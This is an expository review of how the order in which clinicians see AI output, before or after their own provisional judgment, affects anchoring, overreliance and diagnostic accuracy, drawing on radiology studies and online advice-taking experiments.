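# Sequential and concurrent review of AI outputs by clinicians: effects on bias and accuracy

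## The two orders in which clinicians see AI output

Clinicians increasingly diagnose patients with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) software that marks suspicious places on a scan, estimates how likely a disease is, or proposes diagnoses from a written case history. The clinician still decides, and can use the same software on the same case in either of two orders. In *sequential reading*, the clinician judges the case without AI, records that provisional judgment, then sees the AI output and may revise the judgment. In *concurrent reading*, the AI output is available alongside the case from the start.

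### One X-ray, read both ways

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, built an interface that supports both orders. Their 19 participants were veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, and the questions followed those that radiologists answer in their daily work. An X-ray of the chest and abdomen appears on the left, and the radiologist can zoom in and change the contrast. The middle of the screen lists 33 possible findings. For each one, the radiologist sets a likelihood on a slider from 0% to 100%, answers yes or no to whether the finding is present, and says whether a colleague should give a second opinion. Every slider starts at 0% and every answer at "no". The AI gives its own likelihood for each finding, and a red triangle marks any finding it rates at 60% or more.

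In concurrent review, the AI's numbers and triangles are already on the screen when the radiologist opens the X-ray. The radiologist can study the image first or go straight to the triangles, and nobody will know which they did. They fill in one set of answers before moving on to the next animal.

In the sequential order, the same X-ray opens without the numbers and triangles. The radiologist works through the findings, enters a provisional diagnosis, and clicks a button in the top right corner to show the AI output. The radiologist can then change any of the answers for that image or keep them all. The record contains two sets of answers, one from before the click and one from after. In both orders, the radiologist cannot go back to an earlier image.

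Suppose the AI rates a finding at 70% and the radiologist would not have reported it without the AI. In concurrent review, the radiologist sees the AI's triangle marking the finding while still reading the image, so answering "no" means disagreeing with the AI. In sequential review, the radiologist has already recorded a "no" before seeing the triangle, and switching to "yes" means reversing that answer.

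The same steps apply to human patients, for instance in the search for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers, on computed tomography (CT). *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a guide for European chest radiologists, shows three such nodules. The radiologist and the software both found one, only the radiologist found another, and only the software found the third. A sequential reader who missed the software's nodule can add it when the marks appear. A concurrent reader sees that mark from the beginning, but will find the unmarked nodule only by still searching the unmarked parts of the lung. A radiologist who starts with the marks also can't go back to reading without them, because marks that were there at the start cannot be "unseen", as Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impact of Artificial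 Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*.

### Names that mean the same, and names that do not

Different fields have named the two orders separately.

| Field | Sequential reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | second reader, second read | concurrent reader, concurrent read |
| Human–computer interaction | two-step workflow, human-first, AI-follow, delayed prediction | one-step workflow, AI-first |
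| Diagnosis from written cases | AI as second opinion, AI-second, serial | AI as first opinion, AI-first, co-pilot |
| Research on advice | ex post advice | ex ante advice |

The term "AI-first" needs the most care because papers use it in four ways. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, it means that the case and the AI's answer appear together, which is concurrent reading. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of a randomized trial with doctors and a chatbot, uses it for the group that saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, changed the name to "AI as first opinion". This arrangement is close to concurrent reading but can be more extreme, because doctors may see the AI's answer before they have thought about the case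 at all. Singh and colleagues use "AI-first reader" when software goes through the scans and passes only some of them to a radiologist. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), the "AI-first" participants did their five AI-assisted cases before their five unassisted ones, so the term describes the order of the cases and not how participants used the AI.

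"Sequential" is similarly confusing, because it can describe the design of a study. To measure what software adds, an experimenter may ask each reader to judge a case without it and then immediately with it. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) did this with six radiologists and 375 chest X-rays in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. They call the software a "concurrent reader" in the assisted half, although the radiologists had already judged each X-ray without it. The results therefore come from people who had already formed an opinion, and are weak evidence about people who see the software's output without first forming one.

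The cleaner alternative is a crossover design, in which the same person reads the same cases under each condition, with a washout period between readings meant to let memory fade. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers interpreted CT scans of the colon unassisted, with concurrent software and with second-reader software, in random order and at least a month apart. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found washout periods as short as two to six hours and as long as two months, and warns that people remember difficult cases for a long time.

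Even the term "concurrent reader" can refer to a person rather than an AI system. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, from a British lung cancer screening trial, the concurrent reader is a radiographer who marks nodules for the radiologist to accept, reject or amend.

To classify a study with certainty, a reader must know what was on the screen when the clinician first gave an answer, and papers often leave this out. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 papers on lung nodules. Only ten described how radiologists saw the AI results, four of them briefly, and only eight described what the radiologists could do with those results. Where the order is clear, concurrent reading is more common. Of the 131 sequences of interaction in the 105-article review, 67 showed the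 AI's answer together with the case and 28 showed it after a first human judgment. In healthcare, the counts were 14 and 4.

### Arrangements that are neither

Three further ways of working turn up in the same literature.

When AI acts as a *first reader*, the human checks only what the software has marked and does not search the rest of the image. Gleeson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no such use was yet licensed for clinical work, but they worried that young radiologists on call would end up using it this way anyway. This can happen unintentionally when a concurrent reader in a hurry looks only at the marks.

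*Triage* software sorts cases before anyone reads them. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, the software moved scans with a suspected aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, to the top of the radiologists' worklist. A radiologist who opens a case from the top of such a list already knows something about the AI's output, so the reading can't be strictly sequential. That may be acceptable in urgent cases. For *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve health professionals about holding back AI predictions until the clinician has answered. Three of them made an exception for emergencies such as sepsis, where they wanted a high-risk warning at once.

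Finally, AI output can appear *on request*. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) lists this alongside sequential reading as a "cognitive forcing" design, one that pushes people to think before they take advice. Unlike sequential reading, it doesn't require clinicians to settle on an answer first, so they may request the output after ten minutes of thought or as soon as the case opens.

### Counting right and wrong answers

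Nearly all of these studies use two measures of accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls negative. A *false positive* is a healthy case called positive or, in studies that count marks, a mark where there is nothing to find.

In Tomiyama and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, 139 of the 375 patients had a lung opacity visible on the X-ray and 236 had none, according to a CT-based reference standard. In its more sensitive setting, the software alone flagged 135 of the 139, a sensitivity of 97.1%. It correctly cleared only 92 of the 236, a specificity of 39.0%, and raised 144 false alarms, so more than half of the films it flagged had no opacity. With a stricter threshold, it found 129 of the 139 and cleared 129 of the 236, missing more opacities but raising fewer false alarms. The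 six radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 88.7% without the sensitive setting to 92.0% with it, while their average specificity fell from 54.8% to 52.3%. Among these patients, that means about four or five more with opacities found and six more false alarms.

Totals like these don't show how clinicians treated each piece of advice. The advice is right or wrong, and the clinician accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. A radiologist can add a nodule because of a correct mark, or dismiss a false mark and lose only the time it took to look. The other two outcomes are errors, called *overreliance* when the clinician accepts wrong advice and *underreliance* when the clinician rejects right advice. Software that leaves a real nodule unmarked has also given wrong advice, and a radiologist who stops looking there has accepted it.

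Sequential reading makes some of this directly observable. If the provisional answer was right but the advice and the final answer were both wrong, the advice has plausibly done harm, and researchers call the case a *negative consultation*. Concurrent reading provides no provisional answer to check. A radiologist who agrees with a false mark may have followed it or may have made the same mistake unaided, and an experimenter can separate the two possibilities only by comparing the result with those of other readers or of the same reader in another session.

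The four outcomes also explain why an order that makes clinicians agree with the AI less does not necessarily make them more accurate. They accept fewer wrong suggestions but quite possibly fewer right ones too, and the effect on accuracy depends on how many of each they no longer accept. An experiment in which most of the AI's advice is wrong will favour the order that makes clinicians less likely to follow it, while one with a highly accurate AI will favour the other order.

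### Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias

Explanations of why the order might matter draw on a few established biases. *Anchoring* is giving too much weight to the first piece of information, which may be the AI's answer in concurrent reading or the clinician's own in sequential reading. *Confirmation bias* is seeking or weighing evidence in ways that support a view already held. *Automation bias* is following automated advice instead of checking for oneself, either by accepting wrong output or by missing what the system did not flag.

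Authors do not consistently distinguish confirmation bias from anchoring. Sheng and colleagues use "confirmation bias" for the influence of an AI prediction that a clinician sees too early, which most researchers who study reading order would call anchoring. Everett and colleagues describe a further problem specific to chatbots, whose supposedly independent answers can shift towards the doctor's opinion if the doctor enters it first.

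### From second reader to concurrent reader

The choice between the two orders is older than today's AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a medical image, entered mammography as a second reader. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, for use after the radiologist's own reading. The radiologist searched the mammogram, then switched on the marks and rechecked the marked places. Early CAD produced many false marks for every cancer it caught, and these were mainly a nuisance to a radiologist who had already searched the whole image.

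Concurrent use spread mainly because it saves time, since a second pass comes on top of a complete first reading. Gleeson and colleagues describe the second pass as a "time-thief" for experienced radiologists, who already find most nodules and must now dismiss false marks as well. Ewals and colleagues judge concurrent reading "much more feasible" because radiologists' schedules are full. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises manufacturers on how to test CAD, lists "concurrent or second read" among the factors that may affect clinical performance.

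This history makes it hard to compare the two orders fairly. In the lung nodule studies that Singh and colleagues collected, the second-reader experiments run from 2010 to 2021 and include older CAD systems, while the concurrent ones all date from 2020 to 2022 and use newer systems. Any difference between the two groups could therefore reflect the generation of software as much as the order of reading.

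The question is whether, with the same software and cases, recording a provisional judgment before seeing the AI output prevents more diagnostic errors than it causes. It may stop clinicians from following wrong advice, but it may also lead them to reject correct advice. If it does improve accuracy overall, a further question is whether the gain is worth the extra time.

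## Why the order could change a diagnosis

In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues use an invented case to illustrate anchoring on AI output. A radiologist is uneasy about fine spikes at the edge of a breast lesion, but the AI gives it a low malignancy score, so the radiologist drops the worry and reports the lesion as probably benign. A biopsy later shows an invasive cancer. Their second invented case involves no AI. A patient once had a harmless cyst, and a new scan shows a mass in the same place. The radiologist calls it the same cyst, although it has grown and its margins have become irregular. Conti, Capetti and colleagues advise evaluating every image independently before consulting AI output or earlier reports.

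That advice helps with the spiky lesion, but a radiologist who has just answered "benign" without AI and then sees a high AI score is in much the same position as the one who remembers the cyst. An earlier opinion, this time the radiologist's own, makes it harder to accept new evidence.

A perfect reasoner would reach the same diagnosis in either order. Suppose a nodule's appearance raises the odds of cancer fourfold, and the AI's output, which draws on separate features, raises them threefold. Together they raise the odds twelvefold, whichever comes first. Any effect of the order must therefore come from how clinicians differ from a perfect reasoner: where they look, how much effort they will spend on a case they thought they had finished, and how reluctant they are to change an answer.

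### What an unaided first look protects

To find a cancer on a scan, a reader must notice a suspicious area and then decide what it is. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes how a computer mark can interfere with both steps. The mark attracts attention, so people search the marked area first and may search the rest less. Even when they find an unmarked cancer, they may misjudge it. In one experiment, people more often mistook cancers for benign masses when a wrong mark was shown, though the same laboratory has not always found this. Sequential reading hides the marks until the clinician has searched the whole image.

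The evidence is mixed on whether marks narrow a radiologist's search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer. In a mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues cite, readers with AI support looked at less of the breast, although their accuracy improved. Advocates of sequential reading worry about nodules that the software misses. Neither result settles whether radiologists still find these, and the chest X-ray analysis excluded them.

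The first look may also not be fully independent, because a reader who knows that the marks are coming may rely on them and search less carefully. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites eye-tracking evidence from Du-Crow and colleagues that such readers looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than readers without the software did. Kunar's volunteers, who had no medical training, still missed fewer cancers overall when they searched before seeing the marks.

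The statistical argument for sequential reading is that independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose the errors in a clinician's risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the AI's have a standard deviation of 10, neither's estimates are consistently too high or too low, and their errors are uncorrelated. The most accurate weighted average then gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 and the clinician's 0.2. Its errors have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, slightly lower than the AI's alone. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the AI is 1, so including the clinician's estimate doesn't improve accuracy.

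Seeing the AI's number first can correlate the clinician's error with the AI's, because the clinician's estimate then already contains part of the AI's error. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found the same problem when advice seekers influence their advisers. People who mention their own estimate when asking for advice gain less from averaging the answers, because the advisers' errors then overlap with theirs.

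In the formal model in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023), an algorithm ranks some options and a human chooses from those it presents. In the extreme case of anchoring, the human takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth. The pair is then always less accurate than the algorithm alone, regardless of the human's skill or the number of options presented, because the human adds no knowledge to the ranking and can only introduce mistakes. With weaker anchoring, the pair can still be more accurate than the algorithm alone, but this is harder to achieve than with no anchoring.

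Finally, a clinician who makes a provisional judgment first can test the AI's advice against it. A radiologist who has recorded "no nodule" and then sees an AI mark knows that they disagree with the AI, and can look again to check whether they missed something. In concurrent reading, a radiologist's opinion can shift towards the AI's without the radiologist learning that they would have answered differently alone.

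### What a finished judgment costs

The argument for concurrent reading is that the AI output is evidence, and clinicians normally want all the evidence before they decide. A faint shadow behind a rib may mean little by itself. If the AI marks it while the radiologist is still studying that part of the lung, they can weigh the shadow and the mark together. In sequential reading, the radiologist may have dismissed the shadow minutes before the mark appears, and must then reconsider a question they thought they had settled.

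Fogliato and colleagues compare this to recovering from an interruption, which takes mental effort. They also say people resist changing a decision because of the effort they have already put into it, the discomfort of contradicting themselves, and confirmation bias. People report more regret after reversing a decision, despite getting better results. All this would help explain why the radiologists in their sequential group rarely revised their provisional answers.

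The order might matter because recording an answer commits the clinician to it. The best evidence on this point comes from *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), in which 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. The "full view" group read the name of each food, entered an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The "blindfold" group saw a letter in place of the food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

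The students who didn't know what they were estimating did better, with an average error of 66.0 calories. In the full-view group, the average error fell from 91.2 calories before the advice to 76.2 after it, and the students kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. Although they had six opinions, counting their own, they did no better than the plain average of two random people's estimates, which was off by 74.1 calories.

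In the second experiment, students did not record an answer before seeing the advice. Full-view students saw the food's name and six estimates together, much as in concurrent reading, and their average error was 76.0 calories. This was almost the same as the 76.2 for students who had recorded an answer first, although those were different people. Apparently the students formed a private opinion as soon as they knew the food, and favoured advice close to it. If clinicians do the same, their first impressions will influence them about as much in concurrent reading as in sequential reading.

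In a third experiment, blindfolded students answered from the advice alone, then saw the food and were invited to revise. They changed about 80% of their answers and remained more accurate than the full-view group, with an average error of 66.2 calories against 78.2. Of the three experiments, this one most resembles a doctor reading the AI's opinion before thinking about the patient.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that commitment explains their results. They think people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. Uncertainty about how good the adviser is can't fully explain the discounting. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after each answer, and in one experiment they also knew how accurate they and the adviser were. They still gave their own judgment too much weight and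 lost 13% of the accuracy that the advice could have added.

The calorie results can't be applied directly to clinical practice. The students answered alone at a computer with only a small bonus at stake, and the authors accept that the wish to be consistent could be powerful when an opinion becomes public. A provisional reading that stays in a hospital's records under the radiologist's name is much more public than the students' estimates. The students also had no justification for favouring their own views, because they were no better informed than their advisers, whereas a specialist working with mediocre software has good reason to favour their own judgment.

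### Moving the anchor

In sequential reading, clinicians still anchor, but on their own first answer instead of the AI's. In Kunar's experiment, when a mark correctly showed the cancer, volunteers who had already searched and answered still missed it 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw the mark from the start. Kunar suggests that confirmation bias made some who had answered first dismiss a mark that contradicted their answer.

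People also don't always move toward advice they see first. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, asked people to guess ages from photographs, with advice given either before or after their own first guess. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, bad advice, such as a suggestion that a man of 40 was 20 or 60, made people who saw it first less accurate. When the advice was good, people who saw it first tended to adjust away from it, which also made them less accurate.

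People who guessed before seeing advice were more accurate overall. They followed advice close to their own guess but tended to ignore advice far from it. A clinician who does the same may ignore advice that could correct their worst mistakes.

The influence of AI output seems to depend on when people read it, which may not be true of other information. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of shoppers, AI summaries had more influence on people who read them before the customer reviews than on those who read them after. The reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second.

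### Measuring the pull of advice

Researchers measure how far advice moves an estimate with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a clinician first puts the chance of a disease at 40%, the AI says 60%, and the clinician settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A clinician who stays at 40% has a weight of 0, one who adopts 60% has a weight of 1, and one who moves down to 35% has a negative weight of −0.25. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997, and warns that many researchers trim values below 0 or above 1, which can hide the true size of an effect.

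If the AI also says 40%, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. Agreement may still make a clinician more confident or lead them to stop searching early, but the weight of advice can't measure either effect. Small disagreements can also produce very large weights. If the AI says 41% and the clinician moves from 40% to 45%, the weight is 5.

People who make their own estimate before seeing advice usually move less than halfway toward it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found an average shift of 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that averages like these need careful interpretation. An average shift of 30% might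 come from people who always move 30% of the way, or from people who ignore the advice seven times out of ten and adopt it completely the other three.

Psychologists generally treat any weight on advice below 0.5 as too low. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* explains that if both estimates equal the truth plus random error, averaging them is often the best policy. The 0.5 benchmark suits estimates of similar accuracy. In the earlier illustration, where the AI's typical error was half the clinician's, the best weight on the AI's estimate was 0.8. Averaging the two estimates would give a typical error of 11.2 points, which is worse than adopting the AI's estimate.

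In concurrent reading, researchers cannot measure the weight of advice directly, because clinicians give no initial estimate. Rosbach and colleagues instead used each pathologist's unaided estimates from a session two weeks earlier, and found moderate anchoring on the AI. Few researchers do this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 20 used a sequential procedure and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Most of the detailed measurements of reliance therefore describe people who had answered before seeing the AI's advice, even though concurrent reading is more common in healthcare studies.

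### When more overreliance means more correct diagnoses

A simple model shows how these opposing effects add up. Take a diagnosis with two possible answers, yes and no. Without help the clinician is right in a share *h* of cases, here 0.80, and the AI is right in a share *a*. Their errors are independent, and when the two agree the clinician leaves the answer alone. What happens when they disagree depends on two rates. The clinician's errors that right advice corrects make up a share *s*, and the correct judgments that wrong advice overturns make up a share *o*. Then:

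final accuracy = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*as* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

The first term covers cases in which the clinician and the AI are both right, the second covers the clinician's corrected errors, and the third covers correct judgments the clinician keeps despite wrong advice. In the measures Raees and Papangelis describe, *s* corresponds to "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *o* to "relative self-reliance".

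The reliance rates below are invented for illustration. Sequential reading gets *s* = 0.5 and *o* = 0.1, and concurrent reading gets *s* = 0.8 and *o* = 0.5. Only the direction has support from research: *From Evidence to Decision* reports that people who decide first follow less wrong advice, and that experts who decide first also make less use of an AI more accurate than they are. For 1,000 cases, the model gives these numbers of correct answers:

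| | Sequential, AI 90% accurate | Concurrent, AI 90% accurate | Sequential, AI 70% accurate | Concurrent, AI 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right from the start | 720 | 720 | 560 | 560 |
| Clinician's errors corrected | 90 | 144 | 70 | 112 |
| Correct judgments kept despite wrong advice | 72 | 40 | 216 | 120 |
| Total correct | 882 | 904 | 846 | 792 |

With the better AI, concurrent reading leads to more overreliance, with wrong advice overturning 40 correct judgments compared with 8 in sequential reading. Concurrent reading is still more accurate (90.4% against 88.2%) because right advice also corrects 54 more errors than in sequential reading. An experimenter who counted only the overturned judgments would recommend sequential reading, even though it is less accurate.

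With the weaker AI, the ranking reverses. Sequential reading is 84.6% accurate, better than either the clinician or the AI alone, while concurrent reading is 79.2% accurate, slightly worse than the clinician alone. The two orders perform equally well when the AI is about 84% accurate.

The AI accuracy at which concurrent and sequential reading perform equally well depends heavily on the clinician. If the reliance rates stay the same, a trainee who is right 60% of the time does better with concurrent reading once the AI is more than about 67% accurate. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the AI must be more than about 92% accurate. The threshold is higher for the expert because they make fewer errors for the AI to correct and more correct judgments for it to overturn.

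Real clinicians would adjust how often they relied on an AI to its quality, at least if they knew that quality. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling people biased when they follow a system they have good reason to trust. Collins's example is an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues told online workers that an AI was 85% accurate when it was right about 60% of the time. Wherever a change in the procedure led workers to accept fewer wrong recommendations, they also accepted fewer right ones, and by Collins's reading their overall accuracy hardly changed.

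How often people follow advice is a poor guide to how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

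*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. In the invented rates above, sequential readers are better at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between *s* and *o* is 0.4 for them and 0.3 for concurrent readers. They are less accurate than concurrent readers when the AI is 90% accurate only because they follow it too rarely.

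The assumption of independent errors is probably the model's weakest, because a nodule hidden behind a rib is hard for both radiologists and software to detect. With an AI that is 90% accurate, independence implies that both are wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases. If both are wrong in 60 instead, accuracy falls to 86.6% for sequential reading and 89.2% for concurrent reading. The AI is as accurate as before, but more of its correct answers are on cases the clinician had right anyway, and when both make the same error, no disagreement warns the clinician. Sequential reading loses slightly more accuracy, so the AI accuracy at which the two orders tie is lower, falling to 80% if the errors overlap as much as possible.

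A careless first search would reduce accuracy more. If expecting a second look lowers the clinician's unaided accuracy from 80% to 75%, the accuracy of sequential reading drops to 85.5% with the better AI and 81.5% with the weaker one. With the weaker AI, its lead over concurrent reading shrinks from 5.4 percentage points to 2.3.

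## Experiments with people who are not clinicians

Much of the advice to decide before looking at AI output comes from experiments with online workers, who predicted whether strangers would be arrested again or looked for the ingredient on a plate that was highest in carbohydrates. Researchers can recruit hundreds of these workers and give them all the same algorithm, varying only the point at which they see its output.

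### Guessing before seeing the algorithm's estimate

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one version, 1,156 workers read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 workers estimated the chance that borrowers would default on a loan. Each worker judged 40 profiles. Some saw no algorithmic estimate, some saw one alongside the profile, and some gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's.

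The score for each estimate was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, before seeing the algorithm's | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| The same people after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
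| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants who decided first had the best human scores in both versions, but only by a little. They outscored the concurrent group by 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for loans, or 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect.

Most of these workers' improvement over working alone also appeared before they saw the algorithm's estimate for the case. Their first guesses about defendants scored 0.772, against 0.750 for workers who never saw the algorithm. Green and Chen think the workers were learning from the algorithm. First guesses about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and first guesses about loans improved sharply after the first case. We cannot tell whether the concurrent group learned just as much, because they never guessed alone.

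Making a provisional judgment first did not help workers test the algorithm's advice, although that is its purpose. Workers who decided first gave the algorithm no more weight when its estimate was good than when it was bad, and those who happened to see its more accurate estimates rated it as less accurate. Deciding first seemed to reduce racial bias. Workers in the concurrent group rated Black defendants' risk higher than the algorithm did and white defendants' risk lower. The gap between these differences was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 among workers who decided first.

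The two orders may also have differed less in practice than they were designed to. One worker reported trying not to look at the algorithm's number before reaching a conclusion. If the number was on the screen from the start, this amounts to sequential reading.

### Early advice does not always pull harder

A second experiment on re-arrest found the reverse of anchoring. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. Workers gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer for each person. They judged 14 cases on their own, then 25 with estimates from an algorithm that was about 66% accurate. In those 25 cases, 260 workers saw the algorithm's estimate with the person's profile. The others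 answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

The concurrent group's final estimates were farther from the algorithm's than those of the group that decided first, the opposite of what would be expected if early advice acted as an anchor. The concurrent group's estimates were on average 16.1 percentage points away from the algorithm's, while the other group started 18.8 points away and finished 13.3 points away. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question was nearly the same, at 57.4% for the concurrent group and 57.6% for those who decided first. Each group made around 6,500 predictions, so a real difference in accuracy of more than about two points is unlikely.

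People who had already answered moved closer to the algorithm, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest this was because recording an estimate made them more aware of the algorithm's influence. These workers said they had revised 59% of their estimates because of the algorithm, compared with 36% in the concurrent group. They may also have inferred, from being asked the same question twice with one new number on the screen, that the number should change their answer.

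The yes-or-no answers moved much less. Workers who decided first changed only 10.2% of them, and in both groups the final answers matched the algorithm's in 65.4% of cases. Recording only these answers would have suggested that workers mostly ignored the algorithm, although their percentages suggested that they relied on it a good deal. A study that recorded only biopsy recommendations could likewise miss an AI's influence on a radiologist who raises the estimated chance of cancer from 2% to 4% but still recommends no biopsy.

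*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) found that advice had less influence when it came after people had watched a clip than when it came before. Participants watched 20 clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants usually promise to share a prize and 46% then try to take all of it. An algorithm flagged four clips as very likely to end in sharing or very likely to end in stealing, and three of the flags were right. The flags appeared before the clip for 202 participants and after it for 191, and another 204 saw no flags.

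Early flags increased the gap between people's predictions for the two kinds of flagged clip more than fivefold and made the predictions more accurate. Late flags had a significantly weaker effect on predictions and no significant effect on accuracy. The people who saw them late had been asked only to think about their guess, not to record it. This fits the calorie experiments, where students seemed to form an opinion whether or not they wrote it down. Seeing the flag late also made people more confident in their own ability, enough to think they were at least as accurate as the algorithm.

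The two results are hard to reconcile from the data alone. Fogliato and colleagues told workers that the algorithm was well calibrated and showed its estimate for every case, whereas Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told participants nothing about accuracy. Watching someone's face also probably leaves a stronger impression than reading a paragraph about them, and stronger impressions are harder to change.

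Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also list 13 earlier studies. Advice influenced people in all nine where they saw it before making their own judgment, and had little or no effect in the four where they saw it afterward. But the studies differ in much more than timing, and the list omits both re-arrest experiments described here, in which people who had already answered did use the advice.

### Cognitive forcing and wrong advice

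*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that an interface can reduce overreliance. It tested cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. For each of a series of meal photographs, 199 Mechanical Turk workers identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended both the ingredient and the replacement, with reasons, and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

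Two designs showed the recommendation immediately. Three used cognitive forcing: workers answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or had to click a button to see it. Of these three, only the first is sequential reading.

| Correct answers | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
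| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, workers accepted its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing thus reduced overreliance, but people who had no AI still did much better on these questions. For the complete answer, including the replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

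Overall accuracy hardly improved, rising by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 8% to 27%, which should have added almost five points to the total. This implies that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. These figures are rough, but they fit the trade-off in the earlier model, since workers avoided some bad advice but also missed some good advice.

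The improvement on wrong advice was also found for the three forcing designs combined. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, but only about 44 people used each one, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations. With so little data, the experiment had little chance of showing whether recording an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds.

Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them a little less and were less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. Workers who rated a system lower on trust and preference tended to do better when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose an interface by asking staff which they liked might therefore pick the one with which they do worst when the advice is wrong.

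The benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four survey questions and split the workers at the median. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing cut acceptance from 77% to 57% and raised completely correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI suggested the wrong ingredient. In the other half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37% and completely correct answers rose from 3% to 6%, but neither change was significant. Those workers did name the right ingredient more often, 26% of the time instead of 9%. The half who gained more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the other half rated the two about equally.

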